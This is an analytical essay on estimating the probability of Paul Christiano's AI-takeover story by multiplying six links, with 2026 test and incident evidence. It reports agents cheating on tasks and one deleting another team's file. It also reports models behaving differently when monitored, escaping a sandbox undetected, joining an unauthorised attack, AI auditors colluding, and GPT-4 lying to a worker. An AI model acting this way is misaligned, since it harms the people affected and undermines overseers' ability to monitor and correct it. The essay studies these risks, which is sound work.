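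The security startup Gray Swan measures cheating more systematically by putting agents through 25 scenarios. In one, described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

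A rate of 0.8% is low for one task but not for many. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 of them is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

The scenarios test for cheating, so an agent doing ordinary work might cheat less often, though it might also cheat more. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's research, notes that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

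Christiano's story also predicts low cheating rates. In the story, developers eliminate visible cheating early, and the systems learn to avoid anything that people would later recognise as fraud. A fall from 62.8% to 0.8% could mean that a developer has given its models better aims, or that the models have learned which cheats get caught. A reviewer who thinks both explanations predict the fall about equally well should barely change the estimate for link 2. A test would be more informative if the cheating left no trace in anything the developer uses for training, but such a test is hard to build.

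The evidence from deployment is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 217 of them as cheating on a task and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses of AI they were drawn from, so they can't be used to work out how often AI agents misbehave.

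### From small stakes to large ones

Many failure stories rely on the unstated inference that models which cheat when little is at stake will also cheat when a lot is at stake. The same inference appears in the headline of Cawley's (2026) TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The reviewer can treat it as a conditional probability and look for evidence about it.

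Some evidence supports the inference. InternetUA reports that Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents and found that cheating carried over from one problem to the next. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

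There are also reasons to doubt that agents would cheat when the stakes are high. Developers watch high-stakes systems more closely, and some agents appear to refuse certain harmful actions. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, pointed out that one agent had refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious, and another had vetoed a plan to manipulate people at Hugging Face. The second agent had itself uploaded a malicious file, so its choice of what to refuse was odd. The evidence raises the probability of cheating at high stakes but doesn't show how often it would happen.

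### Evidence that auditors miss it

The best evidence for link 3 comes from research on monitors that AISI published in December 2026. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, review what another AI does and try to stop it before it causes harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

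凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read. The previous best model managed only problems that would take them about 6 minutes. 凤凰网科技 also describes a test in which AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

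The 45% applies only to runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, which supports link 3.

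METR's investigation came closer to Christiano's story in one respect, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to a footnote that LessWrong readers discussed, one of these agents failed to make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. People noticed this error, but nobody in the story is able to notice such errors.

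### What the 2026 evidence leaves open

We can learn very little about links 4 to 6 from the evidence about cheating and monitoring. An agent that falsifies a test record has shown that it will tamper with a measure, but link 5 also requires it to beat the people who try to switch it off. METR investigated part of that question at four leading AI companies in early 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the findings, says the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside their developers' control, but could not make them robust against determined efforts to shut them down.

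That finding is several months old and predates the attack on Hugging Face. METR also did not examine ways AI could undermine human control indirectly, which matter most for this story because Christiano's systems spend years becoming indispensable before they take anything by force.

Link 1 is partly supported by observation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AI agents doing long tasks with growing autonomy, so an early form of the handover is visible in deployment. But delegating a long programming task is a much smaller step than delegating most new factories, and the rest of the link is still an argument.

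### Multiplying the links

The probabilities below are illustrations, chosen to show the calculation. Each one assumes that the earlier links have held.

| Link | Best evidence by December 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI runs much of the economy and is judged by results | Early forms seen in deployment | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 2. It would cheat if nobody would find out | Seen in tests | 40% | 60% | 80% |
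| 3. Auditors would miss most serious fraud | Weaker forms seen in tests | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 4. People keep it running anyway | Argued only | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 5. It takes control | Argued only | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 6. People never regain control | Argued only | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The middle column gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 1.5%

The result is 0.04% in the low column and 22% in the high column, about 600 times as much. A reviewer who reports only the 1.5% hides how weakly the evidence constrains the estimate.

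### Looking for shared causes

Suppose the reviewer arrived at the middle figures for links 3, 4 and 5 by thinking about each link separately, which is how people commit the multiple-stage fallacy. All three depend on how fast AI changes the economy. If the change is fast, auditors fall behind, governments have less time to agree on a halt, and people are less prepared to resist. Suppose fast and slow change are equally likely, with these probabilities:

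| Link | If change is fast | If change is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Auditors would miss most serious fraud | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 4. People keep the systems running | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 5. The systems take control | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The averages match the middle column, and multiplying them gives 6% for the three links together. But the correct calculation multiplies within each world first:

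(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1) / 2 = 10.8%

If links 3 and 4 have both held, there is an 88% chance that change was fast. The figure for link 4 should therefore have been 60% instead of 50%, and the figure for link 5 45% instead of 30%. These corrections raise the probability of the whole story from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Auditors can share causes of failure with one another too. If three AI auditors check the same factory and each independently has a 10% chance of colluding with it, all three collude only 0.1% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, however, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If the second and third auditors copied the first at that rate, all three would collude

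0.1 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 8.8%

of the time. Vaid's agents were cheating on tasks with an automated check, not auditing factories, so the 94% may not carry over. Even a much weaker tendency to copy would make a second and third auditor far less valuable than they look. Rejecting a cheat didn't fully solve the problem either, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the one they saw.

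### Adding the other routes

The 2.7% covers only futures in which people hand over much of the economy and then lose the ability to check on it. Christiano mentions another family of stories, in which society is less competent and things go badly wrong much earlier. In these stories, AI commits widespread fraud and theft, and the mechanisms for correcting it break down as civilisation collapses. An AI might also seize control before any large handover, or a small group of people might use AI to do so.

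Suppose the reviewer gives all the other routes together a 5% chance, again as an illustration. If they are independent of Christiano's story, the chance of permanent loss of control by some route is

1 − (0.973 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

Most of the total comes from the 5%, which the reviewer has hardly examined, so the total is less reliable than the careful audit of one story might suggest. An honest reviewer would report the 2.7% and the 5% separately, or also audit a story from each of the other families.

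In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That is a higher estimate of the overall danger than these totals might suggest, but it measures lost value, covers every route to failure, and allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. Because it is not a probability for this story, a reviewer should not adjust the links to match it.

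### Finding the estimate that matters most

To find which estimate matters most, the reviewer moves each one from its low to its high value while holding the others at their corrected middle values.

| Link | Whole story at the low value | Whole story at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI runs much of the economy | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 2. It would cheat | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 3. Auditors would miss it | 1.4% | 4.8% |
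| 4. People keep it running | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 5. It takes control | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 6. People never regain control | 1.4% | 4.1% |

Link 5 changes the estimate most, by a factor of six, and is one of the three links with no direct evidence. Someone worried mainly that the estimate is too low should look at link 3 first, because using its high value raises the estimate most.

The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on links 2 and 3. Even if it made both certain, the probability of the story would rise only to about 11% if the estimates for the later links stayed the same. But the evidence might also raise the estimate for link 5, if the research showed that models cheat to gain power and not because training rewarded a few shortcuts. The reason for the cheating may therefore matter more than its frequency. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents and to let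 independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Readers can also use the table to find where prevention might help, but they would need the minimal cut sets of a fault tree to see which safeguards also block other routes to the catastrophe.

### Naming observations in advance

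The last step is to write down what would change each estimate, before anyone knows the result. Otherwise a reviewer can explain away whatever happens.

| Link | Would lower the estimate | Would raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2. It would cheat | Models stay honest in tests they have no way of recognising | Models cheat much more when they think nobody is watching |
| 3. Auditors would miss it | AI auditors catch nearly all planted frauds | Auditors trained by different companies miss the same frauds |
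| 4. People keep it running | Rival companies all accept a costly pause after an accident | A government exempts its army from a pause |
| 5. It takes control | Developers shut down every unauthorised agent within hours | One keeps running for weeks while people try to stop it |
| 6. People never regain control | Companies pass drills in running essential services by hand | Companies dismiss the last staff who know how |

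The estimates before and after an observation have to be consistent. Suppose the reviewer, who gives link 3 a 40% chance, would lower this to 20% if AI auditors passed a test with planted frauds and raise it to 70% if they failed. Then the reviewer must think they have a 40% chance of failing, because

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4

A reviewer who is sure that the auditors will fail, but still gives the link 40%, should already have raised the estimate.

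We can use the same arithmetic to decide which observations are worth waiting for. The test with planted frauds would move the estimate by 24 percentage points on average, since it has a 40% chance of raising it by 30 points and a 60% chance of lowering it by 20. Suppose an AI company's confession that its auditors had colluded for years would raise the estimate to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening. Waiting to see whether the company confesses would move the estimate by only about one point on average. Failure stories are full of dramatic events like this, but we usually learn more from duller tests.

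The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding such questions. In a 2024 study, its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what would greatly change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, given each possible answer to each question. On average, the questions that would be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

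The result is promising, but it comes from only eight forecasters. The comparison was also easy to win, because people write questions for those websites out of interest or for practical use, and seldom to learn about extinction. And the method measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which could be more or less than they should. A reviewer of Christiano's story could adapt the interviews to link 5 instead of extinction, asking a few people who disagree about that link what they would each have to see by 2030 to change their estimate.

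### The captcha story without its instructions

An audit can go wrong before anyone estimates anything. In 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center tested an early version of GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get a captcha solved, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment.

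The researchers gave GPT-4 the task of getting past a captcha, and one of them carried out its actions on the web. They had also asked it to reason out loud, which is how they knew that it meant to hide being a robot. People often leave out the researchers' role and retell this as the story of an AI that wanted to get past a captcha and decided to hire and deceive a human.

The test supports the claim that a model will lie to a stranger to complete an assigned task. The retelling treats it as evidence that a model will form its own plan to deceive people, a much bigger claim that the test barely supports. A reviewer who wrote "AI systems deceive people on their own initiative" and graded it "seen in tests" would give that link too high a probability, which would also make the estimate for the whole story too high.

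Saying that GPT-4 only did as it was told would overcorrect the story, because the excuse about poor eyesight was its own.

People can make the same mistakes with the Hugging Face attack. A short version, in which AI agents escaped and attacked a company, omits that the test instructed the agents to hack and that many of them had tasks they could not complete as intended. One reader on LessWrong cited an estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible in this way, and argued that impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they joined in despite recognising that it was outside their task. A fair claim for link 2, covering both facts, is that agents will sometimes break rules they understand when their task cannot be done honestly.

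### A tree with hardly any people in it

A group at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on research projects, set out in 2026 to map the assumptions behind arguments for AI catastrophe. In *are we locked into p doom*, one member describes an early attempt, a tree that began with "Dangerous AI occurs" and split into two branches. The branch for the model's capacity had a dozen nodes, such as reasoning ability. The branch for the outside world had two, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". The member observed that one could reasonably call both already certain, so giving them probabilities was almost meaningless.

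Using twelve nodes for capabilities and only two for the outside world can distort the result in either direction. Small errors in the capability nodes can make the total probability far too low if all of them have to hold, or far too high if any one is enough. The two outside-world nodes are both close to certain, so they barely change the total. The calculation therefore leaves out regulators, customers and rival companies, though no one has argued that they don't matter.

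Links 1 and 4 of Christiano's story are mainly about what people choose to do. Setting both to 100% in the corrected calculation raises the result from 2.7% to 6.5%. An author who is more interested in AI than in institutions such as insurance companies and parliaments could easily treat these links as certain by accident. A quick check is to count the links or nodes that describe what people do and to ask someone who studies institutions to expand them.

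### The camp's public map

The group later published an interactive map, which Herrington introduced in *We made a map of the doom debate*. It is a tree of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. Users enter their own probabilities, which determine the total. They can then see how much the total depends on each probability and compare their views with other people's. Two people who disagree about the total can use the map to find the source of their disagreement, which is difficult when each offers only a single number.

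According to the second post of *We made a map of the doom debate*, each node has two probabilities, that its scenario happens and that doom follows if it does. The total is then easy to calculate. If one scenario has a 30% chance and leads to doom in 20% of cases, and another has a 10% chance and leads to doom in 50% of cases, together they contribute

(0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 11%

The post describes the nodes as independent and as mutually exclusive with the others on their level. Strictly speaking, they cannot be both, because if two scenarios exclude each other, learning that one has happened reduces the other's probability to zero. The addition above assumes they exclude each other. If they were independent, the total would be 10.7%.

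Nodes on different parts of the map can also be related. One reader of Herrington's post remarked that whether an AI knows it could cause an existential catastrophe seemed connected to its strategic competence. An AI that is good at strategy would presumably know. A user who changes the figure for one of these nodes to see how much it matters will get a misleading answer unless they also change the other.
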